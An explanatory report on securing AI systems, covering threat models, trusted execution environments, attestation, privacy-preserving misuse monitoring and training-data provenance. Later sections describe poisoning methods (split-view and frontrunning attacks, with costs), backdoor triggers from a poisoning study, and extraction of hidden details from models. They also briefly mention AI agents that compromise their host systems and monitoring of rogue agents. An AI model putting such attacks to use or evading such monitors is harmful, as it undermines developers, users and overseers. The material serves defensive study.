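# Secure computing environments for AI: data, algorithms, software and hardware

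## What is protected, from whom, and the basic tools

A secure computing environment for AI combines hardware, software and cryptography so that people can rely on an AI model even when somebody else owns the computer that trained it or runs it. On an ordinary computer, they have to trust the operator. Whoever administers the machine can read its memory, copy its files and swap one program for another without a remote customer noticing. A hospital that sends scans to a cloud service, or a company that rents servers to run a model it spent millions building, has only a contract and the provider's reputation to rely on.

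The methods for securing AI systems come from cryptography, chip design, software engineering and the statistics of machine learning, and they protect different things from different attackers. A broad promise such as "we encrypt everything" often covers only one step in a model's life and one kind of attacker, so this section starts with the steps.

### From raw data to answers

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) divides a model's life cycle into data preparation, training, use and retraining, with testing at the end of training.

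Developers collect records, throw out the bad ones, often pay people to label each example with the right answer, and set part of the collection aside for tests. Attackers may want to steal the records because they are private (medical files, customer messages) or simply expensive. They may also want to alter the records or their labels, because the model will learn whatever the data contains.

In training, a program treats the model as a function f_θ(x), where x is an input and θ stands for all the parameters together. It compares the model's output with the true answer y, computes a penalty for the error, known as the loss ℓ, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

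θ ← θ − η ∇_θ ℓ(y, f_θ(x))

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. After many steps the program stops, and the final values of θ are the model weights. They hold what the model has learned, so a copy of the weights file is a copy of the model. A thief might also want the training code. A saboteur could change the code or the weights and have a fair chance of going undetected, because the final θ is the result of many tiny updates and nobody can tell from it which examples caused which behaviour.

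Testers then run the model on questions it has not seen. If the developer obtains the questions and trains the model on them, they are no longer a useful test. A dishonest developer also has reason to forge the score, and could submit one model for testing and sell another.

The last stage is use, or inference, when a user sends a prompt and the model returns an answer. Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, points out that someone can tamper with the prompt on its way in, the model itself, or the answer on its way out. Prompts can be as private as any training record. The weights have to be in the memory of every server that runs the model. Retraining on new data, some of it from users, gives attackers all the earlier opportunities again.

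*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, counts both the model and its data as assets to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, adds the know-how behind the model. Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to run, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided he has the chips and engineers to use it. The RAND study cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a researcher may be able to pass on a good idea in a short conversation, which no computing environment can prevent. Secure computing environments can protect weights much better, since a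 developer can keep them as files on a limited set of machines.

### Who distrusts whom

Mo and colleagues observe that the data owner, the host of the computation, the model's owner and the person who receives the results are most likely different parties. Each has reasons to be wary of the others. A data owner may fear that the developer will keep the records, and the developer may fear that the cloud operator will copy the weights. The user would rather neither the developer nor the cloud operator read her prompts, and she may wonder whether the model that answers is the one she pays for. An auditor wants to test the model without showing the developer the test. All of them rely on the chip maker, though it takes no part in the computation, because the hardware protections described below start from keys that it put into the chip.

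In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues simulated one such standoff with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and the developer Anthropic. The institute acted as an auditor with confidential questions, and Anthropic as a developer with a confidential model. Both used stand-ins, with five rows of a biology dataset as the questions and the old public model GPT-2 as the model. Each side reviewed and approved the code, which then ran on hardware that neither side had to trust the other to operate. The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run. Five rows are too few to show much about speed at a realistic scale, but the exercise does show that negotiation adds time of its own.

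Some attackers have no legitimate role, and others abuse the one they have. RAND grades them by how much they can spend on a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but already has access |
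| 4 | Leading state-backed group | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as interception |
| 5 | Top-priority operation of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders share a level with crime syndicates because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that defending against either takes a comparable investment. The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, an earlier study of weight theft that the security company Irregular wrote with RAND. It lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The newer list of attacks on know-how has 44 entries, including bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate.

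A fellow tenant does not fit neatly on this scale. Cloud companies put several customers on one physical server and separate them with a hypervisor, a program that divides the server into virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. Anyone with a credit card can rent another virtual machine on the same server. An ordinary user is in a similar position. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list six things an attacker may control: training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at the time of use, and the ability to send queries. Every paying customer can send queries, and some attacks that extract training data or copy a model require only that ability.

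Classic security trusts the owner of a machine, whereas confidential computing treats the operator as a possible attacker. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers and cloud companies, lists the host's operating system, its hypervisor, its administrators and the owner of the infrastructure among the parties that may have no right to see the data. The stated aim is only to make the operator's attack "not an economically or logically viable" one, and the Consortium concedes that states, for example, may weigh the costs differently. An environment that is secure enough against a curious administrator may therefore fail against an attacker at level 5.

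### Four layers, four kinds of failure

An AI system can go wrong in its data, its learning algorithm, its software or its hardware.

A spam filter that learns from incoming mail learns partly from mail that spammers wrote, and by 2008 researchers had shown that an attacker could use this to corrupt the filter. Corrupting the training data in this way is called poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first such attacks to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms.

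The algorithm can leak private text even when no attacker has interfered with its training and every component works as intended. *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies (Oualha, 2025), describes how large language models sometimes memorise passages of their training data word for word. A user may later get the model to repeat them.

An example for software is LoJax, malware that came to light in August 2018. It infected the firmware, the low-level software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya et al., 2022), an earlier report in the same NIST series, notes that LoJax survived a complete reinstallation of the operating system and that standard virus scans, which ran on top of the infected firmware, did not detect it.

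In the same year, researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that read memory Intel's processors were supposed to keep secret even from the machine's own operating system. The flaw was in the chip, below any software that might have guarded against it. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists Foreshadow among several attacks on protected processors within about two years.

The security engineers' rule that a layer is only as strong as the layers below it holds for software and hardware, but not for data and algorithms. A flawless chip running flawless software will still train a model on poisoned data, and will protect that model as well as it would a good one.

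### Hashes, signatures and encryption

Most of the tools in this field combine three cryptographic operations.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct two files that have the same hash. Two people can therefore check that they hold the same 500-gigabyte weights file by comparing 64 characters. When a computer records the hash of a program, a configuration file or a dataset for later comparison, the record is called a measurement.

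A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The owner keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes are correct or safe, or that the key hasn't been stolen.

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. Protecting data at rest (on a disk) and in transit (over a network) is routine. Data in use is harder to protect, because a processor normally has to work on the decrypted version, which sits in memory where the operator can access it. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by allowing calculation on data without decrypting it. However, it scores low on speed in the Confidential Computing Consortium's comparison, and by itself it gives no assurance that the host carried out the right calculation. The common alternative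 is to decrypt the data only inside hardware that keeps the operator out.

### Trusted is not the same as trustworthy

In security, "trusted" describes a dependency rather than a merit. Under NIST's definitions, as Bartock and colleagues give them in the 2026 draft, an element is trusted if another element relies on it to meet critical requirements, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. On a computer infected with LoJax, the firmware was trusted because every program relied on it, but it was not trustworthy.

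The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a particular guarantee to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, it includes the chips, the firmware, the hypervisor, the operating system, and the staff who can log in to any of them. A single flaw anywhere in the base can void the guarantee, so a smaller base is better. Much of the engineering in this field is aimed at shrinking the base, especially by removing the cloud operator from it.

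The root of trust is the component from which all later checks start, usually a key and a small piece of code fixed in a chip. Bartock and colleagues explain in the 2022 report that keeping this code in read-only memory prevents attackers from rewriting it but also prevents the manufacturer from repairing it. They advise keeping the root as small as possible.

From the root, a computer can build a chain of trust as it starts up. The first piece of code measures the next piece before handing over control, that piece measures the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. With secure boot, the machine also checks each piece against an approved signature or value and refuses to run anything that fails. Alternatively it just keeps a record, often in a trusted platform module (TPM), a small separate chip that guards keys and measurements. The TPM does not overwrite its register with each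 new measurement m. It replaces the old contents with a hash of the two together:

new value = H(old value ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Malicious code that loads late can add to the register, but unless the machine restarts and repeats the measurements, the code cannot set the register to the value that an untampered startup would have produced.

### Isolated execution, and proof of it

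A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to isolate part of a processor's workload from the rest of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires that outsiders be unable to view or change the data inside, or to change the code. Typically the processor encrypts the environment's memory and decrypts it only within the chip, so an administrator who dumps the memory gets only unreadable data.

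But a remote customer cannot see any of this happen. Bursell gives the example of asking Phil, whom he does not trust, to run a program in a TEE. If Phil says he has done so, Bursell still has no reason to believe him. Attestation lets the customer check without relying on Phil's word. The chip measures what is running inside the TEE and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Someone elsewhere checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash of the program that should be there. If the two match, the customer can send the data, or the key that decrypts it.

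Confidential computing requires both isolation and the proof that attestation provides. Under the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), a customer who moves work onto TEE hardware but never checks an attestation is not doing confidential computing.

Attestation establishes which code is running, but that code may still have bugs. Bursell suggests chaining attestations so that a user could trace an answer back through the model to the datasets behind it, though this would not show that the datasets were free of poisoned data. According to the Consortium, the hardware also cannot prevent flaws in the software inside the TEE or some physical attacks. A TEE cannot keep the service running either, because the operator can always switch the machine off.

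Information can also leak from a TEE without anyone opening it, through a side channel such as timing or power use. The Consortium's 2022 analysis gives an example from cryptography, in which a program multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number, one bit at a time. The program performs a doubling for each 0, and a doubling and an addition for each 1. The additions draw extra power, so an attacker who measures the processor's power use closely enough can work out the secret bit by bit. In this case, the programmer has to prevent the leak by inserting a dummy addition for every 0, which makes all the bits look alike.

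ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own and advises users to adopt it only where the expected benefit exceeds the development cost.

### From coprocessors to confidential GPUs

Trask and colleagues date research on secure hardware back to the 1980s. Much of the early work concerned secure coprocessors, small separate computers that kept secrets away from the main machine. The TPM is a similar device. These devices protect keys well but have far too little power for heavy computation.

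The next idea was to isolate part of the main processor. Arm's TrustZone, which appeared in 2004 and was later used in phones, splits a processor into a normal world and a secure one. Apple put its Secure Enclave into the iPhone 5S in 2013. In 2015 Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which let an application set up a protected region of memory, called an enclave, that even the operating system could not read.

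According to Unmitigated Risk, the designers of these processor enclaves intended them for desktop copy protection on single-user machines. Cloud companies wanted them for servers that strangers share, which is a much harsher setting. The first side-channel attacks on SGX came in 2017, and the Foreshadow attack followed in 2018. AMD had taken a different approach in 2016 with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, so customers can move existing software into it largely unchanged. In 2018, an attack called SEVered bypassed this protection by remapping the virtual machine's memory pages.

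Neither episode discouraged the industry. Microsoft began offering confidential computing in its Azure cloud in 2017, the Confidential Computing Consortium formed in 2019, and Google introduced its confidential virtual machines in 2020. By May 2026 the Consortium was describing the confidential virtual machine as the most common form of TEE, with AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA as the main versions.

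All of these protect the central processor, but large AI models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. The trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used an H100 paired with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud, when the GPU's protected mode was still in public beta.

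## The guarantees a trusted environment would have to give

People who distrust an operator can rely only on promises they can check. "No administrator of this server can read your prompts, as long as the processor's isolation works" is checkable, at least in principle, because somebody could show it to be false. "Your data is secure with us" is too vague to check. A checkable guarantee states what the environment promises, who may rely on the promise, which attackers it covers and what must be true for it to hold. Seven such guarantees would address the concerns of the hospital, the model's owner, the user and the auditor.

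| Guarantee | Promise | To whom | Against whom | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Nobody outside can read the records, weights or prompts inside | The owner of each asset | Operator, fellow tenants, the other parties | The chip's isolation works and no side channel leaks |
| Integrity | The output came from the agreed program, model and input | User, auditor | An operator or developer who swaps or alters any of them | The chip reports measurements truthfully |
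| Freshness | Data read back is the latest version written | Everyone who relies on the result | An operator who restores old copies | The attacker cannot rewind the record of what is latest |
| Verifiability | Outsiders can check the other claims for themselves | User, auditor, regulator | An operator who lies about what is running | The chip maker's signing keys are safe |
| Limits on what leaves | Only outputs that the agreed rules allow get out | Owners of data and weights | Users with crafty questions, intruders | The rules also catch disguised leaks |
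| Deletion | Nothing from a request survives the answer | User | Anyone who gains access later | No stray copy or key remains |
| Availability | The service runs when people need it | User | An operator who pulls the plug, attackers who overload the service | Another operator can take over |

### Secrecy and correct computation

The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to keep data secret, which covers model weights because they count as data. The Consortium treats secrecy for the program itself as optional, so a developer who wants to keep a training method secret would have to ask for it separately. Anthropic lists debugging tools such as breakpoints, traces and counters among the features that a TEE disables, because the operator could use them to monitor or alter the running program.

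Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the design of a service for requests that need larger models than an iPhone can run, adds a requirement called non-targetability. An attacker who has broken into one server must not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to it. The attacker might still read a few strangers' prompts, but targeting a particular person would require an attack on the whole system, which Apple expects to be detected.

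Who counts as unauthorised depends on what a service has led its users to expect. Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp promise that only the people in a conversation can read it. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) argues that trusted hardware does not reconcile this promise with AI features. A model in a TEE has to decrypt a chat to summarise it, which creates a readable copy on a machine that none of the participants owns.

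In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) phrase the worry about integrity as "I don't trust that Output = Program (Input)". For a model, the user wants to know that the answer is f_θ(x), computed from her own question x and the weights θ she is paying for. A provider who secretly substituted a cheaper model would violate integrity without leaking anything.

### Controlling what leaves

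A model's answers can leak secrets even when the model is perfectly isolated. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) ran three open models of seven to nine billion parameters inside a TEE. Each model received documents containing names, places and similar details that the owner wanted to hide, and other parties could question the model about the documents. Although nothing was wrong with the hardware, when the questions were attempts to extract those details, two of the models gave some away in every answer and the third did so in 57% of its answers.

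Retraining the models to resist such questions cut the leaks to between 11% and 18% of answers. A separate model that screened the answers and rewrote suspicious ones brought the rate down to about 1%. The true rate may be higher, because Duddu and He counted only details that an automatic detector had marked as sensitive. Screening took 8.6 seconds per answer, compared with two or three seconds to generate the answer, and a rewrite took another 29.4 seconds. They also had to pad every answer to a fixed length, because an observer could otherwise have learned something from how long the model took to generate it.

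A stricter method is to fix the possible answers in advance. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who want to find out who is richer without disclosing their wealth. Each submits a 32-bit number to a model that may reply only "first" or "second". Each reply reveals at most one bit, but someone who can keep asking with made-up figures can halve the remaining range each time and learn the other person's exact wealth after 32 questions. The environment therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the possible answers.

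Limiting outgoing bandwidth is a cruder control that can help protect weights because they are so much larger than answers. Anthropic has raised the possibility of applying such a limit to servers that hold unencrypted weights. At 100 kilobytes per second, sending out a 500-gigabyte file would take about 58 days. Sending out a patient's diagnosis would take a fraction of a second, so a bandwidth limit does not protect prompts.

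### Old copies and leftover copies

An operator who can neither read nor alter the question counter may still be able to restore an old version of it. If the operator saves the encrypted memory while the counter is at zero and restores it after 30 questions, the processor decrypts it normally because every byte is genuine, and the count starts again. Encryption alone does not prevent this, so the environment must separately guarantee freshness.

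The Confidential Computing Consortium treats replay as a grey area, which some vendors protect against and others do not. Bertani, in *Confidential Computing*, compares four commercial designs and gives all of them a tick for memory confidentiality, but only AMD's SEV gets an unqualified tick for replay protection. The DDRop attack targets freshness. Replayed attestations are easier to stop. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip includes it in the statement it signs, so the verifier can reject any older statement.

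Deletion is hard to verify because nobody can show a customer that a copy does not exist. Apple's servers encrypt the storage that holds user data, and the chip discards the encryption key at every restart, so part of Apple's promise to delete data becomes a promise to discard a key. Graphics processors have lagged behind. In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 had no mechanism to ensure that nothing carried over from one job to the next, so operators had to use measures such as switching the machine off and on.

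Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's design, notes that training without leaving a trace is likely impossible because a model's weights retain some of the training data. A training service can promise to delete the records, but the learning algorithm has to provide a separate guarantee about what the model retains of them.

### Checking from outside, and staying switched on

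Apple splits the demand for proof into two requirements. First, the technology must enforce the guarantees, so they don't depend on staff discipline. Otherwise, an engineer troubleshooting the equipment that distributes traffic might log thousands of private requests without meaning any harm. Second, outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that production servers run the same version.

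Inspection is hard to combine with trade secrets. When a program is secret, attestation gives the customer a hash of code she has never seen. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that full attestation is impractical, or even impossible, unless the model and the software around it are open. A developer with secret weights can still offer a weaker guarantee, because a matching hash shows that today's model is the one an auditor tested last month.

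The Confidential Computing Consortium puts attacks on availability outside its scope. Blockchains, which many separate computers run jointly, are much better at staying available. According to Allen and colleagues, Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade. But blockchains do not by themselves keep data confidential. A hospital that cannot tolerate an interruption will probably want a contract with a second operator, and it will then have to protect its data from that operator too.

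### Four published lists

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information from January 2026, names eight research areas for a joint programme of the science ministry, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The other three lists contain properties that a system should have, rather than research topics, but the items in all four lists can be sorted by the guarantee they serve.

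| Guarantee | Confidential Computing Consortium (three properties) | Apple (five requirements) | Duddu and He (six requirements) | UK government (eight research areas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Data confidentiality | No privileged runtime access; non-targetability | Confidential | Digital rights management against copying of weights; advanced cryptography |
| Integrity | Data integrity; code integrity | No privileged runtime access, which also bars loading new software | – | Trusted computing foundations, such as secure boot and attestation |
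| Freshness | A grey area | – | – | – |
| Verifiability | Optional for a TEE, required for confidential computing | Enforceable guarantees; verifiable transparency | Verifiable | Verifiable confidential compute |
| Limits on what leaves | – | Enforceable guarantees, as applied to logs | Confidential, as applied to outputs | Cross-domain solutions (controlled gateways between systems); defence against adversarial machine learning |
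| Deletion | – | Stateless computation | – | – |
| Availability | Out of scope | – | – | – |
| Detecting attacks | – | – | – | Monitoring of the fast links between chips; observability and telemetry |
| Usefulness | – | – | Effective; utility-preserving; efficient; scalable | – |

None of the lists makes freshness a separate requirement, although an attacker who can restore old memory contents can undo several of the other guarantees. Only Apple's list includes deletion. Four of Duddu and He's six requirements concern whether the system is useful, which is reasonable because few people will tolerate a secure model that answers badly or slowly.

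The UK government counts disruption of service among the threats, though none of its research areas is devoted to it. Unlike the other lists, its list also includes AI agents whose own actions compromise the systems they run on. Such an agent starts out inside the protected environment, so keeping the operator out does not contain it, but limiting what can leave the environment might.

### How the layers combine

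Each layer's guarantee is conditional on the one below. From the bottom up:

- **Hardware:** if the chip has no exploitable flaw, its signing key is safe and the attacker stays within the physical attacks the maker planned for, then the chip isolates the work and reports truthfully what is running.
- **Software:** if the hardware guarantee holds and the measured code has no exploitable bug, then the program handles data and weights only as its published rules allow.
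- **Algorithm:** if the software guarantee holds and the mathematics is right, then the training method has its advertised properties, such as a limit on what the model reveals about any one person.
- **Data:** if the algorithm guarantee holds and the people who collected the records did honest and careful work, then the model has learned from sound data and from nothing else.

The software condition is hard to meet. ANSSI warns that programs need hardening against attacks from the host machine, and that sensitive data should be decrypted only after a successful attestation. It found no mature software that combines attestation with the delivery of secrets.

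Anyone who needs all four layers has to add up their chances of failure. If layer i fails with probability p_i, then

P(at least one layer fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄

If each of four layers has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 4%, or 3.94% (1 − 0.99⁴) if the failures are independent. Improving the best layer hardly helps when another is much worse. If one layer has a 10% chance of failing, the overall chance is at least 10%, however reliable the others are.

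Redundant barriers let an attacker through only if all of them fail. Suppose a thief has to get past four barriers, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, he succeeds with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. With four layers that must all hold, each failing 1% of the time, he would succeed about 4% of the time. On paper, the four redundant barriers are therefore about 400 times safer, even though each one is less reliable.

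The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the barriers fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that one failure opens all four, perhaps a stolen administrator's password or a bug in a shared component, the thief's chance of success is at least 1%, a hundred times the calculated figure. Attackers also differ from random faults, because a team that can break one barrier probably has the skill and budget to break the next, and it will look for a shared flaw.

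Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple is extending the service to Google's data centres. For components that could leak user data if an attacker took them over, Apple bases attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so forging an attestation should require breaking both. But the machines are still in the same data centres, and one intruder with physical access might be able to reach both roots.

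Barriers can also interfere with each other. In one of Duddu and He's tests, a model searching a private database disclosed sensitive details in 61% of its answers to indirect questions, such as requests to describe or spell out a name. After the retraining meant to reduce leaks, the figure was 89%. The screening model then cut it to 5%. Multiplying the two barriers' separately measured failure rates would not have predicted this result.

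### Proof of what ran is not proof that it was harmless

Guarantees about the lower layers do not extend to the layers above them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation, which asks whether it was the right system to build. Attestation verifies a very narrow specification, namely that these exact bytes ran on this chip. A model can meet that specification and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger its maker chose. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted the model for backdoors before it enters the protected environment, which is a large assumption given today's methods.

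Data has the same problem. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A trusted computer can prove which website the report came from, but not that it is raining in New York. Likewise, a signed record can show where training data came from, but the data is only about as reliable as its source.

Attested hardware does not guarantee a safe service. In November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' prompts on to many providers, disconnected three of them, one of which apparently runs models only inside TEEs. This does not show that the TEEs failed. A prompt can also leak at a gateway before it reaches the protected machine, or through a flaw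 in approved code, and the customer's secret is exposed either way.

### Hiding prompts and catching misuse

An operator who cannot read prompts also cannot see when somebody is using the model to plan a crime. *FuseFSS* (2026), which presents a method for running language models on inputs the provider never sees, acknowledges this problem and proposes authenticated access, rate limits, and audits of the output at the points where the system reveals it anyway. These measures help against crude abuse, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) points out that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, for instance when a user keeps probing the safeguards or spreads a project over many accounts.

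Anthropic's first answer was to keep data from organisations that previously had "zero data retention", under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing. This policy took effect on June 9, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports a retention period of 30 days for business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Zero retention already had exceptions before this policy. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious requests, for customers with zero retention. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers to investigate or prevent severe risks, and to have people review flagged content.

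The most direct technical reply is to move the check inside the protected environment. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* proposes requiring every model run to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging, so that nobody needs to read users' chats. Anthropic has considered servers that will not process a prompt without a safety classifier's signature. Attestation could then let the user check that the filter reports nothing beyond what she agreed to, and let the operator check that nobody has bypassed it. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI, Tetali argues that such tools can improve safety and privacy together. That seems right for misuse that the filter recognises, but when a prompt evades the filter, no human sees it, so the operator cannot use it to improve the next version.

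OpenAI and Anthropic have also moved towards leaving the evidence with the customer. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026, links related interactions automatically and sends the company a narrow signal about the type of activity. The prompts stay on the customer's own systems, or with OpenAI under keys that the customer controls. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's counterpart, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was in public beta by late November. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This should work against a rogue employee or a misbehaving AI agent, but it looks much weaker when the customer is misusing the model, because the alerts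 go to that same customer.

Both schemes must retain some information. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia objects in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time otherwise. Deletion after use therefore becomes a more limited promise that the provider will keep only this retained signal, and the customer needs a way to check what the signal contains.

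LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests a model from American law, which requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they detect but does not require them to search for it. A similar rule for AI misuse would not force providers to read anyone's prompts. However, a provider that has made itself unable to see prompts would file few reports unless a filter inside the environment detected misuse.

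## Training data: origin, tampering and poisoning

Users of a training dataset need to know where the records came from, whether they have been changed since, and whether they were harmful from the start. Cryptography detects changes very well, and signed records can help establish origin, but neither offers much protection against records that were harmful from the start. If an attacker posts a malicious comment on a public forum and a developer collects and stores it unaltered, the comment will pass every check for tampering and the model will still learn from it.

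### Committing to a dataset

A developer can commit to the contents of a dataset by publishing its hash before training starts. The published hash is called a commitment because if the developer later swaps a record, the dataset's hash will no longer match it. But if the developer hashes the dataset as a single file, an auditor needs the whole file to check one record. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs.

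Suppose a hospital commits to four scans, r₁ to r₄. It computes

h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(r₂), h₃ = H(r₃), h₄ = H(r₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

and publishes only the root. To prove that r₃ is in the dataset, the hospital gives the auditor r₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the scan to get h₃, joins it to h₄ and hashes again to get h₃₄, then joins h₁₂ to h₃₄ and hashes once more. If the result equals the published root, the scan belongs to the dataset, and the auditor has not seen the other three. If the hospital had altered one pixel of r₃, the result would not match.

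Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to the proof, so a dataset of about a billion records (2³⁰) needs 30 hashes. Short records such as dates of birth need random padding before hashing, because otherwise anyone could work out a date by hashing every possible one and comparing the results.

A commitment can cover the data's sources, licences and preprocessing as well as the records, along with quotas on how much each source may contribute, as in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025). (Multiset hashing, a related method, commits to a collection regardless of its order.) The hospital could still train its model on a fifth scan that it left out of the tree, and ruling that out requires a proof about the training run.

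### Records of origin, and where they run out

The main official advice on provenance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance calls for a signed ledger where people can add entries but not remove them. The original data gets a signature, and whoever changes the data signs the new version. Even a cropped image counts as a new entry. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and aborts the run if the check fails.

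This works well for data with a clear owner, such as the hospital's scans. It is harder to do for data from the web, and the guidance describes two cheap attacks on such data.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of images. When one of the listed domains expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. In this attack, called split-view poisoning, later downloaders get different data from what the curator saw. According to the NSA, an attacker can often buy enough domains to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and $60 is enough for one dataset, COYO-700M. As a simple remedy, the curator publishes a hash beside each address, and the downloader discards any image that does not match its hash. This also excludes images with harmless changes, such as resizing.

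Hashes do not help against frontrunning poisoning. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can insert text just before the snapshot and leave the editors no time to remove it. Every later user downloads an authentic copy of the poisoned snapshot, so its hash matches. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia could defend itself by capturing pages in random order, or by freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them.

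A general crawl of the web has no curator to review edits and no original version to hash, and legitimate pages can change by any amount. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, but this would also exclude anything that only one good page explains. They advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data to avoid it, which few developers of language models could do. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in the open training collection Dolma 3 and all of those in another, FineWeb (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*).

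Developers can record exactly which model, prompt and program produced a set of synthetic data. Whether the data can be trusted still depends on that model and the people who instructed it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that somebody may have designed the generating program to produce malicious data, so an auditor may have to inspect the program as well.

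### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. This made large models look safer than small ones, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reported that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data.

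The researchers studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was therefore trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

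Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeds if the finished model writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally without it. The team added the trigger to 300 test passages and measured the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

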